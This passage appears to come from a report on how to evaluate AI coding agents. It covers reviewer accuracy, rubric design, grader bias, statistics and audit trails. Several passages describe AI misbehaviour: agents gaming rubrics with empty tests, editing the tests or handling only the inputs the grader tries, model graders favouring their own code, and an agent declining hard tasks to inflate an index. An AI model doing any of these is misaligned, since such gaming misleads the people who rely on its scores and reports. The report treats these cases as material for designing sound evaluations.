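Even the best reviewer judged fewer than one pair in five correctly. GPT-6 Astra's figures imply that it got about 9% of pairs right, got 7% backwards, and gave both implementations the same verdict in the other 84%. If its two verdicts were unrelated, they would match only about half the time. Its verdicts therefore seem to have depended mostly on something the two implementations shared, such as the request or the author's style, rather than on the error.

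The reviewers' own tests rarely helped. They failed the wrong implementation and passed the correct one in only about 2 to 13% of pairs.

The GPT models were also more lenient towards their own code. Each accepted 68 to 82% of its own wrong implementations, compared with 37 to 52% of other models', and rejected fewer of its own correct ones. Each review ran in a new container with the author hidden, so the code's position in the conversation can't explain this. A reviewer may misread the request the same way the author did, or it may favour the author's style. *Style, Not Self* (2026) found some evidence for style. When only one of two short programs had a docstring (a description written inside the code), Claude chose that program 84% of the time when one program was its own, and 76% when neither was. A benchmark should report self-review separately and have every reviewer judge code from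 the same mix of authors.

### Why studies disagree about reviewers

Reviewers look much better in some studies than in others:

| Study | Code reviewed | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farrag, six models, verdict only | Short Python and Java programs | 1% | 4% |
| Mahmud, 12 models | Hardware modules | 0–26% | 2–59% |
| Shen and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort | Django patches | 45% | 6% |
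| Cuadron and Gupta, ten models | Changes to Python projects | 40–95% | 1–58% |

The type of error probably explains much of the difference. A short program and its specification fit on one page, and most of the bugs are fairly easy to see. The incorrect Django patches had already passed a set of tests, and agents had submitted the incorrect BOBA-Bench code as complete. Reviewers most need to catch errors like these, so results from short programs are weak evidence about reviewing an agent's work in a repository.

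Newer benchmarks test reviewers on bugs from real pull requests. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the best agent's top five comments identified 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before merging and 64.2% of those they found afterwards. The strongest agent in *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) found only about a third of known defects. These true positive rates don't measure how often the same agents would object to correct code.

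### Does the revision follow the critique?

The share of criticisms acted on is the number that the revision addresses divided by the total. A high share isn't always good. Suppose an agent makes 40 criticisms of its own patches, 30 of them justified, and acts on 24 of the justified ones and 8 of the others. It has acted on 80% of each group, so it isn't separating good criticism from bad. A benchmark should report the two groups separately. Where possible, each criticism should include an input on which the code supposedly fails, so that the designer can run it before and after the revision.

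Earlier benchmarks linked critiques to corrections. CriticBench (2024) tested models on solving problems, critiquing answers and correcting them. RealCritic (2025) judged a critique by whether it led to a correct answer. OpenAI trained CriticGPT (2024) to find bugs in code, including some that people had inserted deliberately. Farrag cites that work for the finding that longer critiques can contain more invented defects or give too much space to trivial ones.

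When Farrag's reviewers correctly rejected a program and proposed a fix, the fix passed the tests 93.1% of the time. When they wrongly rejected a correct program, some of their fixes broke it. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) cites a finding that developers accept only a minority of suggestions from the review tool CodeRabbit. *Jagged Judges* (2026) found that judges who changed their verdicts when challenged usually went from right to wrong.

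An agent can't reliably revise its code from a critique that contradicts itself. In 15 of the responses Mahmud collected, the model gave a verdict and then argued for the opposite one. Asking the model to give its reasons before its verdict and to check step by step resolved all 15 correctly and raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 70% to 86%. A critique can also reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the faulty modules but identified the actual fault in only 41%, so an agent that followed its critiques would often have repaired the wrong thing.

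## Scoring with rubrics

Hidden tests check what code does when it runs. They don't show whether a patch duplicates code the project already has, ignores its conventions or leaves obsolete functions behind. Maintainers, the developers who decide what enters a project, reject changes for reasons like these, so a patch can pass every test and still be rejected.

In a study published in March 2026, four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks, 265 of which had passed the hidden tests. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes. For each patch, they decided whether they would merge it, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. They had no automatic checks to consult, and they ignored missing tests because nobody had asked the agents to write any.

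The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, even though the projects had already merged all of them. Either reviewers differ in their standards or the standards have changed. The researchers therefore treated 68% as full marks, so a model whose patches the maintainers would merge on 34% of tasks got an adjusted score of 50%. Even with this adjustment, merge scores averaged about 24 points below pass rates, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches had only style problems, while others broke other code or didn't fix the bug.

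These models date from 2024 and 2025, and each had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor can respond to a reviewer's objections. But later models show a similar gap. SWE Atlas has 70 refactoring tasks, in which agents must reorganise code without changing what it does. Raghavendra and colleagues report that every model they compared would have passed 60 to 80% of these tasks on tests alone, but met the written quality criteria 15 to 40 percentage points less often. According to Siegel, agents often left unused code behind or updated a function in one place but missed other places that depended on it.

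A verdict on whether to merge a patch doesn't show how serious its problems are. The maintainers rated about 85% of the human fixes as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so at least half of the fixes they rejected were close to mergeable. A rubric, a list of written criteria, shows what was wrong with a patch and how much each fault counted.

### How to build a rubric

Each criterion should be one yes-or-no question. The grader, whether a person or a model, should cite evidence for each answer, such as a line of the patch or the output of a command. *Trace2Eval* (2026) specifies in advance what evidence each of its 11 quality dimensions requires. Seven need only the source code, but the other four, including whether the code runs, need evidence from running the program.

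Here is a rubric for the Django username bug, with two sets of weights. Agent C fixes both validators but writes no test and leaves its scratch files in the project. Agent D adds a test and leaves the project tidy, but fixes only the ASCII validator.

| Criterion | Evidence to cite | Weight, behaviour first | Weight, upkeep first | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The ASCII validator rejects "joe" followed by a newline | Output of a run | 30 | 15 | Yes | Yes |
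| 2. The Unicode validator rejects it too | Output of a run | 30 | 15 | Yes | No |
| 3. Both validators still accept ordinary names | Output of the existing tests | 20 | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| 4. The patch adds a test for a trailing newline | File and line of the test | 10 | 25 | No | Yes |
| 5. The patch leaves no temporary files | List of changed files | 5 | 15 | No | Yes |
| 6. The patch changes no unrelated code | The changed lines | 5 | 15 | Yes | Yes |
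| **Score, behaviour first** | | | | **85** | **70** |
| **Score, upkeep first** | | | | **60** | **85** |

The same verdicts put C ahead under one set of weights and D ahead under the other. Designers need to fix the weights in advance, as with the penalties in a cost-weighted loss. They should also publish the verdict on every criterion so that readers can apply their own weights.

Must-pass conditions make a score less dependent on the weights. Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, use two kinds. A blocker is an essential criterion that caps the score if the patch fails it. A gate is a precondition, such as leaving the project's own tests untouched, that reduces the score to zero. If wᵢ is the weight of criterion i and cᵢ is the credit earned on it, from 0 to 1, then:

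- score = 0 if any gate fails
- score = the smaller of Σ wᵢcᵢ and the cap, if a blocker fails
- score = Σ wᵢcᵢ otherwise

If criterion 2 is a blocker with a cap of 50, agent D scores 50 and agent C ranks first under both sets of weights.

Another flaw in the username rubric is that an empty patch satisfies criteria 3, 5 and 6, so an agent that did nothing would score 30 or 45. To prevent this, before releasing a task, Vrdoljak and colleagues grade the unchanged repository and a version with only a comment added. Both must fail every criterion, and the reference solution must pass every one. To meet this rule, a designer could turn criterion 3 into a gate and deduct points for untidiness instead of awarding them for tidiness.

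Partial credit helps distinguish between agents that rarely finish a task. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, the four weakest of seven models earned full credit in 1.0 to 3.8% of runs, but their average scores ranged from 32.2% to 40.0%. SWE Atlas gives no partial credit, so one failed must-have criterion fails the task. In one task, the agent had to explain why an email service sometimes sent replies to the wrong user, using three observations from the running software. GPT-5.4 made two of them precisely but never tested an address that matched no user, so it failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro only read the code and received the same failing result. A benchmark can report both the average score and the share of runs with full credit.

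### Vague and overlapping criteria

"The code is clean" is a poor criterion because two careful graders can disagree about it. For *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected criteria that people had written or checked for existing benchmarks, and still discarded about 6% as ambiguous or impossible to verify. Some depended on personal preference, and others combined several independent conditions. For SWE Atlas, three experts reviewed every task, and a criterion was dropped if at least two considered it invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive.

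Overlapping criteria penalise one fault twice. Suppose the username rubric also included "no user can register a name that ends in a newline". Agent D would lose points for the same omission under both this criterion and criterion 2. To find overlaps, a designer can grade patches that each contain one planted fault. If a patch loses points on two criteria, the designer probably needs to merge them.

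### Criteria copied from the reference solution

A rubric can require the developers' choices instead of a correct result, just as an overly strict test can. Criterion 1 would have this fault if it required the patch to replace `$` with `\Z`, because there are other ways to reject the newline.

The problem can arise even if the rubric's author never sees the reference solution. Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, had a model explore each SWE-bench Verified repository as it stood before the fix and write weighted criteria. The only information the model had about the reference solution was its length. A second model then graded patches without running them. The reference solutions scored 81% on average, and 12% of them met every criterion. They scored lowest on criteria about which files and functions to change,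 averaging 75%.

A reference solution can fail a criterion because the criterion is unnecessary, the solution has a real shortcoming or the grader made a mistake. Gerek and colleagues couldn't separate these causes. But patches that passed the hidden tests scored higher if they were written like the reference solution, so the criteria probably favoured the developers' approach to some extent.

A good way to check a rubric is to grade correct patches that take a different approach. Vrdoljak and colleagues include such patches for 35 of their 100 tasks, and the grader has to accept them. When a patch fails a criterion, a reviewer can also check whether the failure reveals a real fault. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) uses a model to sort criteria into valid and spurious in this way, guided by the reference solution and the hidden tests.

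Hiding the reference solution from the grader can cause a different error. When *SWE-Cycle* (Guan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) removed it from the grader's materials, code quality scores rose by 18.4 points, evidently because the grader missed omissions without an example of complete work. It's better to show the grader the reference solution as one acceptable answer and tell it to accept others.

### Graders that favour length or their own model family

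Model graders can favour longer answers and their own work, according to *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026). Both biases are harder to remove than order effects, which disappear when the grader sees one patch at a time.

In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), people and models graded 24 explanations of software failures. The two groups largely agreed on whether an explanation identified the cause and suggested a useful action. But the models judged about 90% of the explanations brief enough, while the people judged 58% brief enough. Counting words would be more reliable than asking a model about brevity. For a patch, a designer can compare the number of changed lines with the number in the reference solution.

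A model that is being tested may favor its own work if it also does the grading. For SWE Atlas, Raghavendra and colleagues chose Claude Opus 4.5 as the grader because it agreed with people more often than GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro did. But that comparison used answers written by Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, so Claude was grading some of its own answers. Designers should check how often the grader agrees with people separately for each company's models, or use a grader from a company whose models aren't being tested. Graders should never see who wrote the patch.

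Graders also differ in strictness. When judging coding runs, GPT-5.4 tended to turn optional conditions into requirements, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. Peng and colleagues found that any two of these models shared only about a fifth of their errors on average, so a vote among different models can correct some errors. The improvement may be small. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of software specifications, a single model judgment agreed with a human reviewer on 89.9% of criteria on average. The majority of nine model judgments agreed with one of the two reviewers on 92.4% of criteria and with the other on 89.7%.

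### Patches written for the grader

An agent can satisfy the wording of a criterion without doing the work. It could pass criterion 4 of the username rubric with a test called `test_trailing_newline` that checks nothing. Requiring the new test to fail on the old code would prevent this.

Designers can look for such loopholes before an agent finds them. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o tried to write answers that met a rubric but were poor in ways the rubric didn't cover. The better the answers were despite this, the fewer gaps the rubric had. *RubricArmor* (2026) automates the search by repeatedly finding a bad answer that meets the rubric and revising the rubric to catch it.

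ExpertCrowd-SWE applies the same idea to code through control patches, whose correct grade the designer knows in advance:

- Lazy patches do little or nothing and must score low. The benchmark has these for 42 tasks.
- Adversarial patches cheat and must fail. They might edit the tests, handle only the inputs that the grader tries, or switch off the feature under test. The benchmark has these for 30 tasks.
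- Alternative patches are the correct but different solutions described above.

Nearly half of the tasks have at least one kind. The rest depend on the reference solution, the unchanged code and a senior engineer's review.

### When experts disagree

Disagreement among human raters limits how well anyone can assess a model grader. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-examined three sets of human ratings. In one, nine computer science students rated the readability of Java code, and their agreement was only 0.23, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In another, six volunteers rated commit messages from 0 to 4, and the highest and lowest ratings were at least two points apart on nearly half of the messages.

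A shared rubric can help raters agree. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a study in which Shi and colleagues asked developers to judge bug fixes at Google. Agreement was 0.31 when the developers worked independently, and 0.53 to 0.84, depending on the pair of raters, when they used the same rubric. When a model used the rubric, its agreement with the developers was 0.75 on patches where they were unanimous, but only 0.57 on the others.

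These figures correct for chance. For two graders, the usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the graders would agree if their verdicts were unrelated but each kept the same overall share of "met" verdicts. The correction matters most when nearly all criteria are met. Suppose two graders assess 100 criteria:

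| | Grader 2: met | Grader 2: not met |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader 1: met** | 85 | 6 |
| **Grader 1: not met** | 6 | 3 |

Two graders who each mark 91 of 100 criteria as met would agree on about 84 of them by chance (0.91² + 0.09² ≈ 0.836). If they actually agree on 88, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.88 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836), or about 0.27. The low kappa reflects a real problem, because at least one grader finds a fault on 15 criteria and they agree on only three of those. If each grader had marked half of the criteria as met, the same 88% agreement would give a kappa of 0.76. The two human reviewers in *SLR-Eval* agreed on 89.6% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.75. Designers should therefore publish the table of agreements, or at least both the percentage agreement and kappa.

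To test whether a model can replace a human rater, He and colleagues hold out one rater at a time and compare that person's ratings with the median of the others. Overall, the best model graders from the three original studies agreed with people less well than a held-out human did, and newer models were not consistently better. A model seemed to outperform people on some disputed items, but further checks showed that this could result from how the researchers combined the ratings and selected the items. A benchmark should report disputed criteria separately, with each expert's verdict.

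### What grader errors do to a score

Two rates describe a grader's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of met criteria that it marks as met, and specificity is the share of unmet criteria that it marks as unmet. If t is the true share of criteria met, then:

apparent share = sensitivity × t + (1 − specificity) × (1 − t)

Suppose a grader has 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. An agent that meets 50% of the criteria appears to meet 55% (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5), and one that meets 60% appears to meet 62%. Both scores are too high, and the gap between the agents shrinks from ten points to seven.

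A designer can estimate both rates by having people grade a sample, then reverse the formula:

t = (apparent share − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This works only if the same rates apply to both agents. If the grader were more lenient towards the weaker agent, with a specificity of 70%, that agent would appear to meet 60% of the criteria, almost as many as the stronger agent.

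The example's balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) is 85%, which isn't especially pessimistic. Peng and colleagues tested 18 models on 843 verdicts about coding runs that averaged 49,400 tokens. GPT-5.4 had the highest balanced accuracy at 89.4%, close to the human annotators' 90.5%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 85.0%, and several open models scored below 80%. The models often accepted partial evidence as complete or added requirements that weren't in the criterion.

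Asking a model about several criteria in one request is cheaper but less accurate. With four or five criteria per request, every model tested this way did worse on coding runs, often by ten points or more. Repeating the question and taking a majority vote helped, but most of the benefit came from the first three to five votes. For SWE Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same verdict in all five repeats on 99.2% of criteria, so voting would hardly change its results.

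Requiring an answer to pass every criterion magnifies grading errors. If a grader has 90% sensitivity and its errors are independent, a perfect answer has only a 35% chance of passing ten must-have criteria (0.9¹⁰). With 98% sensitivity, the chance is 82%. SWE Atlas questions about codebases average 10.5 criteria, all must-haves, so even a fairly accurate grader could fail many correct answers.

When Gerek and colleagues generated new rubrics for the same tasks, a patch's score changed by 11 points on average. Scores typically varied about four times as much between rubrics as between repeated gradings with one rubric. Designers should therefore use one rubric per task and the same grader version for every agent, and regrade old results if either changes.

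Even a noisy rubric can rank patches reasonably well. In the same study, when one patch for a task passed the hidden tests and another failed them, the passing patch scored higher about 83% of the time. But 18% of the failing patches scored at least as high as the average passing patch, so the rubric would be a poor substitute for working tests.

### Four current designs

| Benchmark | How it grades | How it combines the results | Main weakness |
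|---|---|---|---|
| ExpertCrowd-SWE | Almost entirely by running code | Weighted score with blockers and gates | Says little about readability or style |
| Senior SWE-Bench | Fixed tests, tests written for each solution, and a separate judge of quality | All tests must pass, and each quality score must reach a threshold | Agents don't all face the same tests |
| SWE-Cycle | An agent that reads and runs the code | Scores of 0 to 2 for each part | Depends on one commercial model |
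| SWE Atlas | Tests where possible, and a model that checks criteria | Every must-have must pass | One wrong verdict can fail a task |

ExpertCrowd-SWE comes from Toptal, a company that supplies freelance engineers. Its criteria are written with the question "would you merge it?" in mind, but model-graded criteria account for less than 1% of the total weight. That low weight makes the scores more repeatable, though many of the problems maintainers complain about probably go unmeasured. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 67.3%, but only 26.6% of its runs earned full credit. Blockers and gates lowered the score in about 10% of all runs without changing the ranking.

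The requests in Snorkel AI's Senior SWE-Bench don't prescribe a design, so correct solutions can have different function names and structures. A validation agent follows instructions from experts to write tests that fit each submission. To count as a "tasteful solve", a patch must pass these tests and the fixed ones, score above 0.5 on the rubric, and avoid excessive code. It must also score more than 2 out of 5 both for following the project's practices and for quality relative to an expert's solution.

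These thresholds can change the ranking. Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash passes all the tests in 44.2% of runs, compared with 35.8% for GLM-5.2, but GLM has more tasteful solves, 17.9% against 14.7%. The gap in tasteful solves is about three percentage points on a benchmark of 100 tasks, so it could easily be due to chance. The thresholds also create sharp cut-offs, since a rubric score of 0.51 can count as a success but 0.50 can't.

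SWE-Cycle has 489 tasks in which an agent sets up a project, writes the fix and writes the tests. Its grader, SWE-Judge, is an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 that gives one score from reading the code and another from running it. If the tested agent's own tests are poor, SWE-Judge improves them using the official ones before it checks the fix. Its verdicts matched human annotations in more than 95% of the cases sampled for each type of task. Guan and colleagues also examined 371 cases in which SWE-Judge disagreed with conventional scoring scripts, and people sided with SWE-Judge in 98.6% of them. A sample of disagreements can't reveal errors that both methods make, such as accepting the same faulty patch.

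A small team can combine these approaches by having software check as many criteria as possible. In the username rubric, the team can check the first four criteria by running code and the fifth from a list of changed files. Only the sixth needs a model or a person to judge whether a change is unrelated. A wrong judgment there would change the score by 5 points under the first set of weights and 15 under the second.

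## Sample size, repeated runs and what to publish with a score

Even with perfect tests and graders, a score is only an estimate, because a benchmark contains a small sample of the tasks an agent could face. For a pass rate p on n independent tasks, the 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

| Tasks | Margin at a 50% pass rate, in points |
|---|---|
| 50 | ±13.9 |
| 100 | ±9.8 |
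| 200 | ±6.9 |
| 500 (SWE-bench Verified) | ±4.4 |
| 731 (SWE-bench Pro, public set) | ±3.6 |
| 2,294 (original SWE-bench) | ±2.0 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks.

The rate of successful corrections has a wider margin of error than the pass rate because it counts only the tasks an agent first gets wrong. Suppose an agent repairs 20% of its errors. If it initially fails 80 of 200 tasks, the margin on that 20% is about ±9 points. If it fails only ten and repairs two, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 51%. A margin of ±10 points takes about 60 initial failures, which means 150 tasks for an agent that initially passes 60% but about 1,200 for one that passes 95%. This is a good reason to give strong agents existing faulty work to correct. Small samples also bias estimates of calibration error upwards.

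### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

When two agents attempt the same tasks, the tasks that both solve or both fail reveal nothing about which is better. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, both agents solve 40, neither solves 28, agent E alone solves 18 and agent F alone solves 14. E leads by 58% to 54%. If b and c are the numbers that each agent alone solves, the standard error of the lead is:

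SE = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Here the paired standard error is √(32 − 0.16) / 100, or about 5.6 points, so the 95% interval for E's lead runs from −7 to +15. Treating the scores as if they came from different tasks would raise the standard error to 7.0. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the improvement from pairing "free" because it needs no extra runs. Even with pairing, a benchmark would need about 1,560 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of four points, assuming the agents disagreed as often as they did here.

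Leading agents are often much closer than that. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, applied paired tests to the 30 highest-scoring entries on SWE-bench Verified and found no significant difference in any of the 29 neighbouring pairs. The top ten all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51, so only the other 164 could distinguish them. Removing the tasks that the top 20 all solved or all failed more than doubled the spread in scores, from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but still produced no significant differences between neighbours, because the paired test already ignored those tasks. On the original SWE-bench, which has more tasks and had a much wider range of agents, 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs differed significantly.

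The top score on a long leaderboard also tends to be too high, because the agent in first place has usually benefited from a lucky choice of tasks. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this effect by repeatedly resampling the tasks and ranking the agents again. They estimated that the scores of the two leaders of SWE-bench Verified, tied at 79.2%, were 0.9 points too high. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Their method puts 13 of 173 entries in the top tier, so a benchmark would do better to publish tiers than a strict ranking.

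### Tasks from the same repository

The formulas so far assume independent tasks. Tasks from one repository share code, conventions and test tools, so an agent that copes well with one of them will probably cope well with others. Suppose 100 tasks come from ten repositories, ten from each, and an agent solves eight tasks in each of five repositories and two in each of the others. Its pass rate is 50%, and the simple formula gives a margin of ±9.8 points. To allow for the grouping, Miller adds up the deviations within each group before squaring them:

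SE = √(Σ (solved tasks in repository − expected number)²) / n

Every repository is three tasks above or below the expected five, so the standard error is √(10 × 3²) / 100, or 9.5 points, and the margin grows to about ±19 points.

SWE-bench Verified's tasks are spread particularly unevenly across its 12 repositories. According to *Pairing Matters* (2026), 231 of the 500 tasks come from Django. *RealSWE* (2026), a different benchmark from Specific Labs' Real-SWE, measures this concentration by the effective number of repositories, 1 / Σ pᵢ², where pᵢ is the share of tasks from repository i. For Verified, this number is only about 3.9. An agent's score on Verified is fairly good evidence of how well it works on Django, but much weaker evidence of how well it works on Python projects in general.

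Grouping tasks by repository also affects which differences are convincing. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) compared Qwen3.6 under two harness conditions. On SWE-bench Verified, one condition's solve rate was 17.2 points higher, but that condition led in only six of 11 repositories and tied in the rest. With the repository as the unit of analysis, that result falls just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06). On SWE-bench Pro, the lead was 13.0 points but appeared in all 11 repositories (p = 0.006), so this smaller lead is better evidence that the advantage would carry over to a new project.

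For the same reason, the 5,600 requests in BOBA-Bench aren't independent. Treating them as independent would give a margin of ±1.3 points. Cuadron and Gupta instead resampled whole projects, and their 95% interval for Claude Opus 5.5's completed chains is 61.3% to 71.9%.

### Running each task several times

An agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three open models in two harnesses, ten times per configuration, on all of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. Setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the variation. In two runs at that setting, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens on a Django task, then phrased its next step differently. One run searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place,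 while the other searched the whole folder and solved the task.

With several runs, a benchmark can report how often an agent succeeds at least once and how often it succeeds every time:

| Model | Average of single runs | At least once in five runs | Every time in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-Preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral 2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

The figure for at least one success is useful only if somebody can pick out the working patch. The average suits a user who delegates a task once and merges the result, and the last column suits one who needs the same kind of job done reliably every day. The choice of figure can reverse a ranking. GPT-6 Astra completed 53.2% of BOBA-Bench's chains in an average attempt and GLM-5.3-Flash completed 51.1%, but over eight attempts GLM completed 77.5% at least once and GPT completed 63.9%.

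Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, on a fixed set of tasks, detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs per agent and detecting a one-point improvement takes about 36. Repeated runs don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks, so running 100 tasks five times is not equivalent to running 500 tasks once. In Miller's example, where task difficulty is evenly spread, running each task twice instead of once reduces the variance of the score by a third, running it four times reduces it by half, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds. For a new benchmark, three to five runs per task is a reasonable start, after which the money is probably better spent on more tasks from new repositories.

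### Harnesses, time limits and machines

The largest differences in score can come from the harness, the software around the model. Liu and colleagues found nine harnesses used with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified. The model solved 168 tasks in the weakest and 317 in the strongest, a range of 29.8 percentage points. Different teams submitted these results at different times, so the difference can't all be attributed to the harness. Changing the harness doesn't always help. When Cuadron and Gupta moved four models to three other harnesses, none of the models completed more chains. A leaderboard entry should therefore name the model, the harness and the version of each. Only 61 of the 134 Verified entries that Liu and colleagues examined had a single usable model label.

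Computing resources affect the score even when the model and harness stay the same. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment that ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six levels of memory and processing power. The success rate was six percentage points higher with no limits than with strict ones. Increasing resources to about three times the recommended level mainly reduced container crashes and hardly changed the score. Beyond that, the agent could use approaches that had been impossible before. On one statistics task, some models start by installing a large set of data science packages, and under a tight limit they run out of memory before writing any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory.

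The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic suggests being sceptical of leads under three points unless the settings are known to match.

Time limits can penalise slow agents in the same way. For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench maintainers gave every task an eight-hour limit, and leading models then rarely or never ran out of time. A generous limit makes the score a cleaner measure of ability, but the score doesn't show how many tokens an agent used. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens on that version and Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion, so designers of benchmarks with loose limits should report token use or spending beside the score. They should also decide before the first run whether a timeout counts as a failure, and publish the number of timeouts.

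### Why one index is a bad idea

People will ask for a single number from a benchmark that measures several qualities, but an average of the scores can be misleading. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) defines scores from 0 to 1 for consistency, robustness, calibration, discrimination and safety. Its formula for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on a task, so an agent that fails every task every time scores 1. That is sensible for a measure of consistency, but it would be absurd to count it towards an overall grade.

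Agents can also raise an index by doing less. Suppose the index is the average of the pass rate, the share of submitted patches that are correct, and one minus the expected calibration error (ECE). An agent passes 54 of 60 easy tasks, on which it states 90% confidence, and 10 of 40 hard ones, on which it states 60%. Then it starts to decline the hard tasks:

| | Attempts everything | Declines the 40 hard tasks |
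|---|---|---|
| Correct patches | 64 | 54 |
| Wrong patches | 36 | 6 |
| Pass rate, all tasks | 64% | 54% |
| Correct among submitted | 64% | 90% |
| 1 − ECE, submitted patches | 86% | 100% |
| **Index** | **71** | **81** |

The agent solves ten fewer tasks but gains ten points. Counting each declined task as a failure with 0% confidence of success wouldn't fix this, because that prediction would also be perfectly calibrated.

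Declining may still be the right decision, depending on how much harm a wrong patch does. If a correct patch scores 1, a wrong patch scores −k and a declined task scores 0, then attempting everything scores 64 − 36k and declining the hard tasks scores 54 − 6k. The two are equal when k is one-third. When k is 0.1, attempting everything scores 60.4 and declining the hard tasks scores 53.4. When k is 1, the scores are 28 and 48. The right choice therefore differs between a hobbyist who tests each patch in a minute and a bank that merges patches overnight.

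It is better to publish separate figures for the pass rate, correction rate, false reversal rate, calibration, discrimination, critique accuracy, edge-case coverage and share of tasks declined. If the designer also wants a ranking, it should come from a formula like this one, with at least two sets of costs shown.

### The audit trail and the case for secrecy

Ganhotra wants an audit trail to accompany each benchmark score. Otherwise, an engineering director who reads "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation may reorganise a team because of it without learning that some tasks were memorised or unfairly graded. Ganhotra complains that OpenAI produced no such trail when it withdrew SWE-bench Verified or SWE-bench Pro.

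OpenAI set a better precedent in 2024, when it released its reviewers' annotations for the SWE-bench tasks they had screened. Two years later, Liu and colleagues used the difficulty ratings to study the 51 tasks that none of the top ten agents solved. Reviewers had rated 14% of those tasks as taking under 15 minutes, compared with 49% of the tasks that all ten agents solved. This suggests that many of the unsolved tasks are hard rather than simply broken, which nobody could have checked from a summary percentage.

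Publishing a second score on the clean tasks shows how much the faults matter. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks and repaired them. Scores rose by up to 12 points across 19 agents, but the ranking hardly changed. The original scores had therefore ranked the agents about right but badly understated how much work they could do. Small exclusions need explaining too. Epoch AI reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that it runs 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 don't work reliably on its machines, and calculates that leaving them out could change a score by at most 3.2 points.

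The objection to all this openness is that it uses the benchmark up. Cuadron and Gupta released their hidden tests, reference solutions, run logs and grader, so anyone can check their results, and anyone can train on them. Run logs are especially revealing, since a successful one contains a solution. But most of an audit trail doesn't expose the tasks:

| Item | Public tasks | Sealed tasks |
|---|---|---|
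| Audit result for each task | Label, reasons and any disagreement | Label only, under a code number |
| Leak checks | Method, rates and marked tasks | Method and rates |
| Scores | All tasks and clean tasks, with intervals | The same |
| Result and stated confidence for every run | Yes | Yes, under code numbers |
| Settings | Harness and container versions, processors, memory, time and cost limits | The same |
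| Run logs, tests and solutions | Yes | To an independent auditor, then to everyone on retirement |

A designer can make sealed labels easier to trust by collecting all the tasks first and then choosing at random which half to publish. Outsiders can audit the public half, and the share of faults they find is a fair estimate of the share in the sealed half. SWE-bench Pro's design doesn't allow this, because its public, held-out and commercial sets come from different repositories. A random split would also make it easier to attribute a growing gap between scores on the two halves to contamination. With 200 tasks in each half, though, the gap for one agent has a margin of error of about ten points, so only heavy contamination would be detectable.

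On balance, Ganhotra's rule is right for any score used to sell or choose a product. Secrecy justifies delaying the release of tasks and logs, but not withholding the labels, intervals and settings. Companies could meet that standard for their internal benchmarks without revealing any code.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified when it was 18 months old. Both that decision and its later decision on SWE-bench Pro came after the scores had appeared in product launches. Stating a benchmark's retirement conditions at the start gives users some warning and makes it harder for the owner to drop the benchmark when the results become inconvenient.

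Terminal-Bench has such a rule for single tasks, and removes a task once every model in the latest generation solves it five times out of five. Version 4.0 has 66 tasks after eight removals, two under this rule and two because solutions had become public. The version number shows how a change affects old results. A new first digit means agents must run the tasks again, a new second digit means existing patches need regrading, and a new third digit means old scores still stand.

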